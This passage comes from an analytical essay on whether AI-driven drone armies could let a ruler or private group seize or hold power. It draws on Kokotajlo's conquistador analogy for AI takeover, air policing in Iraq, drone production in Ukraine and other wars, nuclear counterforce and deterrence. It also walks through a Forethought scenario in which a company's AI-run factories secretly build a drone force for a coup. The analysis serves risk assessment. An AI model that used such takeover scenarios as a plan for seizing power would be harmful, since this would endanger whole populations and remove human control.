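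The other big objection, raised by Matthew Barnett and other readers in comments on the essay, is that smallpox brought by the Europeans was the main reason for the conquests. By some estimates it killed between 60 and 90 percent of the Incas within a few years, including an emperor, whose death set off a civil war. Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Afonso's success, and that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had killed their emperor and allied with the Tlaxcalans. He also argued that even if disease had killed 90 percent of the enemy, the conquerors would still have beaten a force 1,000 times their size, instead of 10,000 times.

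Barnett thought this last step wrongly assumed that an empire's strength falls only in proportion to its losses. When most people are dead, ill or nursing someone, and nobody knows who is in command, a society has lost far more than nine-tenths of its strength. Barnett seems right about that, though Kokotajlo's reply about timing is a good one in the case of Mexico. Kokotajlo had added the caveat that such conquests happen "in times of chaos". He withdrew it after reading three long histories, and repeated in a short talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, that his opinion hadn't changed.

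Kokotajlo also says that the conquistadors had few failures, which is doubtful. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the Spanish governor had sent to arrest Cortés, later landed in Florida with about 300 men, of whom four survived. Spanish expeditions against the Maya of Yucatán failed twice before one succeeded in the 1540s, and the Mapuche of southern Chile stayed independent for three centuries. Afonso failed to take Aden, the port that guarded the Red Sea. The Aztecs and Incas had emperors whom an invader could capture, whereas the Maya and the Mapuche had no single ruler and were much harder to conquer. This evidence suggests that a country is safer from a small force if many people can give orders than if everybody waits for orders from a single office.

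### Policing Iraq from the air

The closest thing to a test of controlling a population by machine took place in Iraq, which Britain took from the Ottoman Empire in the First World War. Britain lost hundreds of soldiers and spent tens of millions of pounds fighting a revolt there in 1920, and thousands of Iraqis were killed. Winston Churchill, then the minister responsible for the colonies, wanted a cheaper way to control the country. In October 1922 the Royal Air Force took charge of security with eight squadrons, or about 100 aircraft. The British called this method air control.

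When a tribe refused to pay taxes or sheltered rebels, officials sent an ultimatum, often with a warning that aircraft would come. If the tribe did not submit, the aircraft bombed its houses, crops and animals, and kept coming back so that nobody could return home or bring in the harvest. The RAF called this an inverted blockade. It was supposed to work by making life impossible without killing many people, but it killed a lot of them. Arthur Harris, a squadron commander who later led the bombing of Germany, wrote in 1924 that four or five aircraft could practically wipe out a large village in 45 minutes and kill or injure a third of its people.

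British military spending in Iraq fell from more than £20 million in 1921–22 to a few million pounds a year by the mid-1920s, which made policing the country from the air look cheap. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because the 1921–22 figure includes the cost of an army sent to put down a revolt. Britain also moved part of the cost on to the new Iraqi government.

Britain used ground forces as well as aircraft to control Iraq. It kept armoured cars and several battalions of British and Indian infantry there for years. It also paid the Iraq Levies, a force drawn largely from the Assyrian Christian minority, and built up an Iraqi army. By the mid-1920s the Levies and the Iraqi army together had roughly 10,000 men for about three million people, or a little over three per thousand, not counting police. RAF intelligence officers lived in the districts and learned what each sheikh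 had done, because pilots could not tell from 2,000 feet.

In the Kurdish north, the RAF bombed the town of Sulaymaniyah repeatedly in 1923 and 1924 to dislodge Sheikh Mahmud Barzanji, who had declared himself king. Troops eventually had to occupy the town, and Mahmud revolted again in 1930. In *The Myth of Air Control* (2000), the historian James Corum argues that the RAF greatly exaggerated what aircraft had achieved without soldiers.

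Air control did worse in towns. Britain tried it in Palestine too, and cut the garrison there to almost nothing. When riots broke out in August 1929, aircraft were of little use in the narrow streets, where attackers and victims lived side by side. The British had to rush in troops from Egypt and Malta, and by 1938 they needed around 20,000 soldiers to suppress an Arab revolt. Unlike bombers, small drones could fly down those streets, but they still couldn't arrest anyone.

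One officer, Lionel Charlton, did refuse. He was the RAF's chief staff officer in Iraq, and in 1923 he visited a hospital in the town of Diwaniyah and saw what the bombs had done to people there. He objected to the policy and asked to leave his post. The air force sent him home and kept bombing. With about 100 aircraft, Britain needed only a few hundred pilots and observers, and nearly all of them obeyed orders. They saw villages from the air and rarely visited the hospitals. Air control thus removed much of the risk of refusal decades before anyone could build an autonomous weapon, but Britain still depended on thousands of Iraqis and Assyrians on the ground.

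### What bombing can make people do

In *Bombing to Win* (1996), the American political scientist Robert Pape examined 33 air campaigns between 1917 and 1991 to see whether air attack can force a government to give in before it has lost. He distinguished punishment, which hurts civilians until their government yields, from denial, which destroys a government's ability to reach its goal by fighting. Punishment almost never worked. Bombed civilians became frightened, tired and busy with survival, but they didn't turn on their rulers.

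Denial worked more often. American bombing of North Vietnam from 1965 to 1968 failed, in Pape's view, because the communists were fighting a guerrilla war that needed few supplies. In 1972 they attacked with tanks and artillery, which needed a lot of fuel and ammunition, and bombing then helped to make them accept a settlement. Michael Horowitz and Dan Reiter tested the theory statistically in 2001 and also found that bombing was more likely to succeed when the target's army was vulnerable, while the vulnerability of its civilians made no difference.

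Armies were often vulnerable to air attack partly because they were also fighting soldiers on the ground. Malkasian's *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts* notes that air power got the credit for forcing concessions in Bosnia in 1995 and from Serbia over Kosovo in 1999, although substantial local forces were fighting on the ground in both wars. The question of whether air power needs ground troops came up again in 2026, when Washington was still debating whether to send troops to Iran after it had begun bombing the country. The Stimson Center's *The Future of American Airpower* judged that the task force in the region was large enough only for a limited ground campaign.

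Pape's results don't fully apply to a ruler who threatens his own subjects. In Pape's cases, the people who suffered did not decide whether to give in. A family in Hamburg, for example, could not surrender on Germany's behalf. But a ruler can ask each of his subjects for something they can do themselves, such as going to work or staying indoors, and stop hurting them when they do it. Iraqi villages were in this position in 1923, and many of them paid.

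The RAF's demands on those villages were simple, though, and an official could see whether a tribe had handed over its taxes and rifles. Wartime bombers could not spare the obedient people in a city they were attacking. A fleet of small drones might be able to spare them, which would make punishment work better than it did in Pape's cases, but only if the ruler could find out who had obeyed, the problem Kalyvas described.

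## Would rivals and ordinary citizens get the same weapons?

The Iraqi villagers whom the RAF bombed in the 1920s had rifles but could not have bought a bomber, whereas anyone today can buy a small drone for less than the price of a good phone. Drones also contain mostly commercial parts and have served weaker sides well, so many writers expect them to spread force instead of concentrating it. If these writers are right, a ruler with an automated army would face rebels, officers and foreign states with much the same machines, and the argument's fourth premise, that nobody else could match the ruler's force, would fail.

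T. X. Hammes, a retired US Marine officer, argued in *Cheap Technology Will Challenge U.S. Tactical Dominance* (2016) that progress in drones, AI and manufacturing was empowering ever smaller political groups, "extending even to the individual". He expected insurgents to benefit first because their drones can identify targets more easily. A group with no tanks doesn't need drones that can tell one army's tanks from another's, whereas a ruler's drones have to tell rebels from loyal citizens. Hammes also thought swarms would favour the defender, which would help anyone trying to keep an army out of a province.

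### Millions of drones at a few hundred dollars each

The best evidence for this view is the FPV ("first-person view") drone, a small attack drone whose pilot sees through its camera. Just Security prices it at $300 to $400. vctr.media's *The Hidden Costs of FPV Production* (2026) gives 10,000 to 35,000 hryvnias (very roughly $230 to $800) for a larger model. Chiu (2026), in *Ukraine Kills Russia's $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone*, reports an especially lopsided exchange, in which the helicopter cost as much as 47,500 of the drones.

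Production has grown just as strikingly. РБК-Україна's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* quotes Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, who estimates that Ukraine will make 8–9 million FPVs in 2026. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) gives a similar figure for capacity, more than 8 million, and counts over 160 manufacturers. Struck-Feshchenko (2026), in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, reports the president's figure for drones of every kind. The only Russian figure is for planned production, and it comes from Ukraine's commander-in-chief. Romanenko (2026) quotes him citing intelligence in *Russia deploying additional forces to counter Ukrainian UAVs*. The totals for all Ukrainian drones in 2025 and for the United States come from Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine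 will build 7 million drones in 2026*.

| Country and year | What the figure counts | Drones a year | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2022 | FPVs | 3,000–5,000 | output |
| Ukraine, 2025 | FPVs | about 3 million | output |
| Ukraine, 2025 | all military drones | at least 4 million | output |
| Ukraine, 2026 | FPVs | 8–9 million | Firsov's estimate |
| Ukraine, 2026 | all drones | 10 million | Zelensky's statement in July |
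| Russia, 2026 | FPVs | 7.3 million | plan, according to Ukraine |
| United States | combat drones | about 100,000 | press estimate |

At Firsov's rate, Ukraine makes 10,000 FPV drones in about ten hours. Tom Davidson thought that number might be enough to seize a country. They would cost $3–4 million, which thousands of private individuals could afford.

But most of this output depends on a state's money. Ukraine's procurement agency contracted for about $8 billion of drones in the first half of 2026 (Euromaidan Press, *Ukraine contracted $8 billion in drones this year*, 2026). Allies also help, with the European Union making a single payment of €1.2 billion in October (Powers, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, 2026). A rebel movement with a hypothetical $20 million a year could buy 50,000 FPVs at $400 each, but Ukraine's agency committed 400 times that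 budget in six months.

Weapons with a longer reach also cost much more, so ordinary people can afford only short-range drones. Defence Blog's *What Ukraine's drones really cost* puts the drones that Ukraine sends deep into Russia at $110,000 to $300,000 each. Russia makes about 10,000 drones a month to wear down air defences, according to Ukrainian military intelligence in NV's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes*, while it plans to make about 600,000 short-range FPVs a month.

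### Armed groups, and states that adapted

Armed groups adopted drones later than the prices might suggest. In a later essay for the Hoover Institution, Hammes recalls working with ten insurgent groups in the 1980s, all of which refused advanced equipment because they wouldn't trust their lives to it. Commercial drones first flew in the late 1990s, but he finds that insurgents began using them for surveillance only in 2014 and for attacks in 2016, after the technology had become widely familiar to hobbyists.

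Islamic State, the jihadist group that had captured the Iraqi city of Mosul, needed a special unit to build and fly its drones. The unit kept detailed records to help it improve. In early 2017 the drones dropped so many grenades that the Iraqi advance on Mosul nearly stopped for a day, according to the American general Raymond Thomas. The coalition brought in jammers and bombed workshops. DJI, the Chinese company that made many of the drones, changed its software to stop them flying over parts of Iraq and Syria. Islamic State lost Mosul that July.

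Myanmar's resistance got much further. After the military seized power in February 2021, engineers and students who had fled the cities adapted commercial drones for groups fighting the army. In October 2023 three ethnic armies attacked across northern Shan State, dropping large numbers of small bombs from drones, and took more than a hundred army posts within weeks. In January 2024 more than 2,000 soldiers surrendered in the town of Laukkai. That August the rebels captured Lashio and its regional command headquarters, the first the army had ever lost.

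The army then copied its enemies. It set up drone units, bought Chinese drones and jammers, and conscripted tens of thousands of men. China, which wanted a quiet border, restricted supplies to the ethnic armies and pressed them to stop fighting. One of the ethnic armies gave Lashio back in April 2025, and the military retook other towns that year. The resistance kept large parts of the country, but its advantage in drones had lasted perhaps a year. Automation would also make a surrender like the one at Laukkai less likely, because machines would have no reason to give up.

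Syria is the best evidence that cheap drones can help bring down a dictator, though they probably just sped up a collapse that happened mainly because soldiers wouldn't fight. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, an Islamist group that governed the province of Idlib, had developed its own attack drones and used them when it advanced on Aleppo on 27 November 2024. President Bashar al-Assad fled to Moscow eleven days later. His badly paid soldiers had mostly abandoned their posts, and Russia, Iran and Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, were in no position to rescue him again.

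The technology is still spreading. Pope (2026), in *Will Ukraine's drone lords seize power?*, cites reports that Colombian cartels have sent recruits to Ukraine to learn to fly FPV drones. He also writes that Hezbollah now attacks Israel with drones that trail fibre-optic cables, a technique from the war in Ukraine. Jamming can't stop these drones, so Israel's army, one of the most advanced in the world, has had to catch up with an armed group.

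### Money, organisation and know-how

Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that how fast a military innovation spreads depends on how much money it takes and how much an organisation has to change to use it. Civilian uses lower the cost, because companies already make the parts. Change is hardest for organisations that are old, experiment little and define their purpose narrowly. Aircraft carriers require a lot of both money and change, and very few navies operate them well. Suicide bombing is cheap, but a group has to rethink how it recruits and fights. Older groups such as the Provisional IRA never adopted it, while many younger ones did quickly.

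On this theory, small drones should spread to flexible groups, rich or poor, as happened with Islamic State. Few governments and hardly any rebels should manage to field a drone force that could police a whole country, because it would be expensive and an army would have to reorganise itself around the machines. But swarm software reduces the skill that operators need, so a badly organised militia might be able to buy a capability it could never have developed through training, if somebody were willing to sell it.

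Andrea and Mauro Gilli, two Italian scholars of military technology, doubted that drones would spread much power. In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), they pointed out that even rich countries with large arms industries had struggled to build or use advanced drones, which need satellite links, bases, analysts and trained crews. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), they argued that weapons have become too complex to copy from stolen plans. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 by the 2010s, and much of what experienced engineers know about making them work together exists only in their heads. Imperial Germany matched Britain's new battleships within a few years, but China took far longer to build a rival to the American F-22 fighter, even with the help of espionage.

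The Gillis were writing about much more elaborate aircraft than FPVs, so the millions of FPVs don't necessarily refute their argument. The FPV spread because it left out nearly everything that made those aircraft difficult. Some of the difficulty has returned, because drones at the front need updating every six to 12 weeks. A hobbyist can probably still build a two-year-old design, but keeping a drone up to date takes engineers in constant contact with the people who fly it. AI that could replace those engineers would help whoever had access to it and weaken the Gillis' argument.

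### What may stay scarce

A drone's body is easy to make, but many of the parts inside come from China. RUSI (2025) finds that China dominates the production of motor magnets, sensors and older types of computer chip, although production elsewhere is slowly growing. Ukraine now assembles nearly all the main components of its drones. But according to the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian defence research group, Ukraine makes none of the tiny parts that go on circuit boards, and produces no carbon fibre, optical fibre or motor magnets on an industrial scale. The institute also reports that most critical components still pass through China in some way.

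Larger countries have bottlenecks too. KSE Institute's *Harnessing Ukraine's Drone Innovations* (2025) identifies scale as the main American problem, because approved suppliers make few drones and sell them at high prices. *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026) describes leaked documents about one planned carbon-fibre plant that could raise Russia's output of Shahed-type attack drones by 78 percent by 2029.

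These bottlenecks would constrain most would-be dictators as well as most rebels. The big exception is the Chinese government, which could cut off its own citizens and many foreign armies without losing access itself.

Computing is scarce only for some purposes. The Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia carried a commercial Nvidia minicomputer despite Western sanctions, so small chips evidently get through. But sorting the messages and movements of a whole population, or training the most capable AI models, takes data centres, which governments and large companies own and can guard. If a developer publishes a model, citizens can use it too, but they won't have the government's data.

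Governments and companies that control communications networks have power over anyone who relies on those networks. Iran's government shut down the internet during the protests of January 2026, which would have disrupted any citizens' force that relied on it. In 2022 Elon Musk declined a Ukrainian request to turn on his company's Starlink satellite service near Crimea for a naval drone attack.

A state's biggest advantage is probably its information about people. Rebels can see where a barracks is, but a government has to work out who the rebels are, and it already has registers, phone records and cameras to help. This can involve a lot of data. CSIS reports that the Israeli military's data on Microsoft's servers more than doubled between March and July 2024, to over 13.6 petabytes, partly because its own servers were under strain. A state that rents this capacity can lose access to it. In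 September 2025 Microsoft withdrew some services from an Israeli military unit after journalists reported that the unit was using them to store Palestinians' phone calls.

Rebels need much less of all this if they only want to make a province ungovernable. They can stop convoys and kill officials with a few thousand cheap drones, without knowing where five million people live. The power to stop others from governing may therefore spread much faster than the power to govern.

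### Barbara Walter's second thoughts

The American political scientist Barbara F. Walter, who studies civil wars, no longer thinks that drones would favour citizens. In *Ukraine Changed How I Think About Civil War*, Walter (2026) begins with Ukraine's resistance to a much larger enemy and asks whether Americans fighting an oppressive government would have a similar advantage. She first thought they would, because most of the country's engineers, programmers and drone enthusiasts work outside the Pentagon, and big armies buy equipment slowly and pass decisions through many layers.

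She then considered the government's response. It would learn, perhaps slowly. It would also have far more money, factories, computing power and data, and would be fighting on its own territory. Surveillance would help it find rebels among the population, and autonomous weapons would reduce its need for people willing to kill fellow citizens, even if a person still approved each attack.

Walter suspects that many of the surviving rebels would give up. Ukrainians expected to lose their country if they stopped fighting, but Americans might decide that living under a dictator was better than dying. She concludes that the same technology could make societies harder to conquer and governments harder to overthrow. She ends by warning that if everyone eventually has autonomous weapons, nobody will control the outcome and everyone will lose.

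Events in Myanmar followed her sequence fairly closely, though China's intervention makes it hard to say how much the army's own adaptation achieved. Her starting point is weaker. Ukraine is a state with a defence ministry, foreign allies and billions of dollars for drones, so its success is not good evidence of what citizens could do alone. Her prediction that rebels would give up is a guess, as she signals with "I suspect", and past bombing has sometimes driven people towards insurgents. She also treats the government as a single actor, but if the army split, each side might inherit some of the factories, operators and databases.

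Glau Hansen, a reader commenting on Walter's article, pointed out that the government is building this capacity before anyone has rebelled. This is a serious problem for the optimistic half of Walter's account, because the early period in which citizens have the advantage might never come.

### When several sides have drones

Sudan gives reason to doubt that factions would check one another if drones spread widely. Its ruler Omar al-Bashir built up the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group with roots in the militias of Darfur, partly as protection against his own army. Both forces turned on him in 2019, seized power together in 2021, and have been at war with each other since April 2023. In a conversation published by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), one speaker said drones were making "perhaps a decisive difference" there. According to Global Rift's *The Vanishing Front Line* (2026),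 drones caused nearly three-quarters of the civilian deaths that UN human rights monitors documented in Sudan in the first ten months of 2026.

Monitors can't reach every village, so the true share may differ. Neither side has been able to rule the whole country. Diffusion is supposed to provide this kind of check, but the check has done very little to protect civilians from either side.

A faction that drives out a tyrant can also become a tyrant in the territory it controls. The Houthis have used drones and missiles, many of them Iranian or based on Iranian designs, to defend their rule over much of Yemen, where they imprison critics and have detained dozens of UN employees. In Syria, after Assad fell, forces aligned with the new government took part in killings on the coast in March 2025 in which about 1,400 people died, most of them civilians from Assad's Alawite minority. In Haiti, by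 contrast, gangs controlled most of the capital, and in 2025 the government used explosive drones against them with the help of a private American security company. The attacks killed hundreds of people, including children, and the gangs still held most of the city at the end of the year.

More factions also mean more possible wars. Three factions form three pairs, and ten form 45. Suppose each pair has a 2 percent chance of going to war in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one war that year is then about 6 percent with three factions and about 60 percent with ten (1 − 0.98⁴⁵). Real factions form alliances and deter one another, so the true chances could be lower, but a war between two of them can also draw in the rest.

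Ukraine's experience suggests that widespread drones needn't lead to this. Combat units there choose many of their drones through a state marketplace, and Pope describes the makers and commanders as emboldened while older centres of power have lost influence. In July 2026 Zelensky dismissed his defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, whose enthusiasm for drones had made him popular with younger people, and Fedorov's supporters demonstrated across the country. But the state still pays for most of the drones, and everyone involved has a common enemy. The end of the war would be a harder test, because it would leave many trained pilots looking for work.

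Cheap drones also did not help the Iranians whom security forces shot in January 2026. A few hundred dollars buys a drone, but a crowd that gathers in one evening has no trained pilots or commander. If only governments and established armed groups can organise a drone force, ordinary people may face several possible oppressors without a weapon of their own.

### How long a lead would have to last

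A leader who is ahead for only a few months might still make the advantage permanent. Suppose the leader's weapons are *L* months of development ahead. The leader makes *g* months' worth of progress each month, and rivals make *f*. After *t* months, the gap is

*L* + (*g* − *f*)*t*.

If rivals progress at rate *f* and the leader at rate *g*, rivals close a lead of *L* months in *L*/(*f* − *g*) months when *f* is larger than *g*, and otherwise never. Copying is often quicker than inventing, so suppose *f* is 1.5 and *g* is 1. Rivals then close a six-month lead in a year. But if the leader spends that year arresting engineers, seizing workshops and blocking imports, and this slows rivals to the leader's pace, the gap never closes. The lead has to last only until the leader controls what rivals need to make progress.

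The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. It had few bombs at first, and its people had just been through World War II. Toyotomi Hideyoshi, by contrast, made his advantage last by confiscating the peasants' weapons.

In Ukraine, a technical lead may last only weeks. CNAS's *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024) found that drones had not given either side a decisive edge, partly because both kept innovating in response to each other. But each side has factories, laboratories and foreign suppliers that the other can't simply shut down, while a government's domestic opponents have to experiment within reach of its police. A six-week lead, though short in a war between armies, could give a government enough time to round up a few hundred people whose names are already in a database.

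Foreign governments are much harder to hold back, so a lead over them would probably fade. But as Amodei points out, a balance of power between countries would not protect citizens from their own governments.

### Evidence that would favour one side

The clearest evidence for concentration would be a government that retook a rebellious region with far fewer soldiers than such campaigns used to need, and then kept it working and paying taxes. Myanmar's army conscripted tens of thousands of men for its recovery, so it isn't an example. Another sign would be if every drone needed updates from a few suppliers to stay useful, especially if those suppliers could disable drones remotely, as DJI's software partly did in Iraq. A fall in the number of independent makers would be a third sign, though Ukraine has 160 or more, which is encouraging for now.

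Evidence for diffusion would include an armed group with no foreign sponsor that stayed effective for at least two years after the government acquired its own jammers and drones. Affordable magnets and circuit-board parts from many countries outside China would also be evidence. The hardest test is whether a town could protect itself. Powers mentions interceptor drones that cost just under $2,000, about five times the price of an FPV drone. If towns could defend themselves for less than it cost to attack them, without obeying a local warlord, the spread of drones would start to protect ordinary people.

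## Would deterrence stop a small group that had such a force?

Deterrence might still stop a group with better weapons than anyone else, if somebody could threaten to respond to an attack with enough harm to outweigh what the group would gain. This doesn't take an equal force. North Korea would lose a war with the United States but could inflict terrible losses. Whether such a threat would work against an automated force depends on whom the force attacks: a foreign state, the ruler's own citizens, or the government of the country where a private group built it.

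### Invading a country with nuclear weapons

Suppose the group controls a state's automated army and uses it to invade another country. If that country's nuclear weapons survive the first attack, it can destroy the invader's cities, including the capital, even if its own army loses every battle. Strategists call this a second-strike capability.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even with advanced AI, a state with a massive lead in wealth and conventional arms could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* adds that nuclear war plans often assume the conventional fighting has gone badly, so a very fast defeat by machines need not end deterrence.

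Forethought suggests that people who seized power in the country with the most advanced AI might go on to control the rest of the world. If Fearon is right, they would have great trouble doing so by invasion.

But only nine states have nuclear weapons, and the others depend on allies or on nobody wanting to invade them. The weapons also don't prevent smaller attacks. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, and Ukrainian troops held part of Russia's Kursk region for months after August 2024. Neither Britain nor Russia responded with nuclear weapons. A state with a good drone force could take an island or a border district and bet on the same restraint.

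### Could drones find the hidden missiles?

Governments protect their nuclear missiles by putting them in concrete silos, driving them around on trucks and hiding them in submarines. An attack meant to destroy these weapons before anyone can fire them is called counterforce.

The American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have argued since 2006 that such protection is getting weaker. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), they calculated that an American submarine-launched warhead had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about an 80 percent chance by 2017, mainly because it had become more accurate. They also modelled radar satellites and drones over North Korea, and concluded that truck-mounted launchers could travel unseen on few roads. On this view, a country can lose its second-strike capability, especially if its arsenal is small.

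Better drones and AI could make mobile launchers and submarines easier to find. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes drones that watch launchers for long periods, software that combines their reports almost instantly, and sensors in narrow seas that detect passing submarines. It also gives reasons to doubt that these would be enough. Someone still has to send each launcher's position to a weapon, and the launcher can move before the weapon arrives. Small underwater vehicles have little power and communicate poorly through water. Watching even the narrow seas would take so many sensors that batteries and electronics, as well as AI, would have to improve a lot.

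In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney considers a more exotic attack, in which tiny drones set off small explosions to jam the missiles' launch mechanisms. He expects the attack to miss some missiles, leaving perhaps dozens of warheads ready to fire. Fearon points out that the attacker also couldn't rehearse on the real arsenal. The defender could add decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its computers from outside networks.

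To prevent retaliation, an attacker has to disable every launcher, which may fail even if each one is very likely to be destroyed. If a country has 100 launchers and an attack has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. At 95 percent each, it is about 0.6 percent. The attacker's chance could be much higher if the losses aren't independent, for example if a cyberattack on the system that sends launch orders disables many weapons together.

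*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a first strike would look worthwhile. Let π be the probability that the strike disarms the enemy, *V* the value of winning, *D* the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and *I* a fixed cost of attacking. The attacker breaks even when π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* = 0, so the prize has to be worth at least

*V* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π.

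If *D* is 1,000 and *I* is 10, the prize has to be worth about 1,730 to justify an attempt with a 37 percent chance of success, but only about 20 to justify one with a 99 percent chance.

That calculation uses the probability the leader believes. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that stability depends on what leaders think the technology can do. A ruler who has replaced his skeptical generals with machines and flatterers might be told that the probability is 99 percent when it is really 37 percent.

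The other side's fear is dangerous too. A government that thinks its missiles will soon be easy to find may prepare to launch them at the first warning, or let local commanders decide when to launch. A treaty is unlikely to reassure it. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* notes that satellites can see missile silos and submarines under construction but can't see what a computer is running, so nobody could check a promise not to build software that tracks missiles.

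The sceptics seem right about large arsenals, at least for now. Lieber and Press have a stronger case about countries with a few dozen warheads and no quiet submarines.

### What foreign governments do about repression

Nuclear deterrence does almost nothing to protect people from their own ruler. A foreign president can threaten to destroy a country's capital if its army invades a neighbour, but the same threat is useless when the ruler shoots protesters in the capital, because the strike would kill them too. The threat is also hard to believe, since few governments would risk their own cities over a massacre abroad.

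A ruler with nuclear weapons can use them to deter foreign intervention. When Soviet tanks crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956, the United States did not send troops, largely because it feared a wider war. A small group that seized control of a nuclear-armed state and its arsenal would have this protection from the start.

Other countries do sometimes intervene against weaker rulers. NATO bombed Serbia for 78 days in 1999 and forced its troops out of Kosovo, but more than 800,000 Kosovo Albanians fled or were driven out in the meantime. In Libya in 2011, NATO aircraft stopped Muammar Gaddafi's forces outside Benghazi and helped rebels overthrow him, and the country later fell into civil war. Neither Serbia nor Libya had nuclear weapons, and Gaddafi had given up his programme to build them in 2003.

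Intervention went much better in the Gambia. President Yahya Jammeh lost an election in December 2016 and refused to leave office. The following month, neighbouring states sent in troops, the Gambian army chief said his men would not fight them, and Jammeh went into exile after almost no fighting. In 2023 their regional bloc threatened to invade Niger after a coup there. The army supported the junta, Mali and Burkina Faso promised to help defend it, and the bloc backed down. If Jammeh had had an automated army that obeyed only him, the neighbouring states might have backed down in the Gambia too.

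**Sanctions** harm the countries imposing them less than a war would, and their record is poor but not hopeless. The standard study, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), counted about a third of 204 attempts as at least partly successful, with a similar share among those that aimed to change a regime or make it democratic. Robert Pape re-examined 40 successes from an earlier edition and accepted only five. He thought force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others. Both counts may understate what sanctions can do, because the data may miss rulers who gave way when first threatened in private.

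Sanctions helped end apartheid in South Africa, where the government needed foreign loans and the support of white voters and businesses. A ruler with an automated force would need fewer supporters, so making them poorer would put less pressure on him. He might, however, need imported chips and motor magnets more than an ordinary dictator does. Blocking those imports could hurt him badly, although small chips still reach Russia despite sanctions.

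Supporting exiles has worked worst when they had to defeat an army. About 1,400 Cubans landed at the Bay of Pigs in 1961 with American backing, and Fidel Castro's forces beat them in three days. More than 50 governments recognised Juan Guaidó as Venezuela's president from 2019, but Nicolás Maduro stayed in power because he kept control of the army. American troops seized Maduro in a raid in January 2026, and his own vice-president took over.

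A raid like that might do more damage to an automated dictatorship, because machines that obeyed only one man would have nobody to obey once he was gone. The ruler could prevent this by naming a successor whom the machines would then obey, but that successor would gain from his death.

Foreign governments can also help the ruler, as Saudi Arabia did in Bahrain and Russia and Iran did for years in Syria. Drones would make such help much easier to provide, because a government with spare drones could give the ruler an obedient force without risking its own soldiers' lives.

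### A private army against its own government

A private group has no nuclear arsenal to deter foreign countries, and soldiers have no duty to obey it. But the government can't use nuclear weapons against a force in its own capital, so the outcome depends on whether ordinary soldiers and police would stop the group.

The threat of prison does little to deter plotters who expect to control the courts soon. They are more likely to hold back if they expect to fail, and past coups give them good reason to expect that, except in very small or badly divided states. In 1978 the French mercenary Bob Denard overthrew the government of the Comoros, an Indian Ocean island group, with about 50 men. He was the power behind its presidents for most of the next decade. When he landed again in 1995 and captured the president, France sent several hundred troops, and he surrendered within days.

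In June 2023, Yevgeny Prigozhin, whose private company Wagner had been fighting in Ukraine, turned on Russia's defence ministry. His men took over the army's headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, and a column of several thousand got within a few hundred kilometres of Moscow, shooting down several military aircraft on the way. Russia had the world's largest nuclear arsenal and an army many times the size of Wagner, yet hardly any ground units tried to stop him. Prigozhin turned back after about a day in return for a promise of safety, and died in a plane crash two months later.

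Prigozhin's mutiny shows that a much larger army may fail to deter a private force or crush it promptly. But Prigozhin was a famous wartime commander with admirers in the Russian army, much of which was in Ukraine. He also depended on the state for money and ammunition. Soldiers would have less sympathy for a technology executive, so they would be less likely to stand aside.

A government today would probably notice a private army big enough to fight its own army, as Forethought expects, but police can be slow to act on smaller arsenals. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo built a nerve-gas plant and killed eight people with the gas in Matsumoto in June 1994. Police raided its main compound only after it attacked the Tokyo subway in March 1995.

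The secret build-up that Forethought describes would leave little warning. In one version, the government tries to break up a company whose AI has replaced its staff and runs a huge base of factories and robots. The chief executive has the robots make an army of tiny drones, which attack important military and government officials. Thousands more then patrol the capital.

Such a plan is easier to keep secret if fewer people know about it and it takes less time, and the two effects multiply. Suppose each person who knows has a 0.1 percent chance of giving it away in any month. With 200 people and two years of work, the chance that the plan stays secret is less than 1 percent (0.999⁴⁸⁰⁰). With 20 people and six months, it is 89 percent. A factory can also expose the plan, because it draws electricity, takes deliveries and has to buy explosives from someone. In the scenario, the factories already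 exist for ordinary business, which hides most of this.

If the attack came as a surprise, the army's response would depend on who could order it. When only the president and a few generals can send troops into the capital, killing or trapping them might keep everyone else from acting for the day or two that matters. Commanders who can act on their own are harder to stop this way, but they may hesitate or work against each other, as Russian commanders seem to have done in 2023. An army that survived the first day could also bomb the group's data centres and factories, whose locations would be known, or cut off their power.

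The group might try to keep the army from attacking by making threats of its own. Fearon worries less about AI helping great powers conquer one another than about AI helping individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons. A group with such weapons could threaten to use them if the army attacked, and deterrence would then protect the plotters.

For now, the armed forces of any large, reasonably united country would easily defeat a private drone force. A plot would have a real chance if the plotters had the leap in AI that Forethought assumes and the government failed to notice what they were doing. It would also do much better if a president or senior general supported it, since their orders could keep the army in its barracks.

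### Sabotaging a rival's AI

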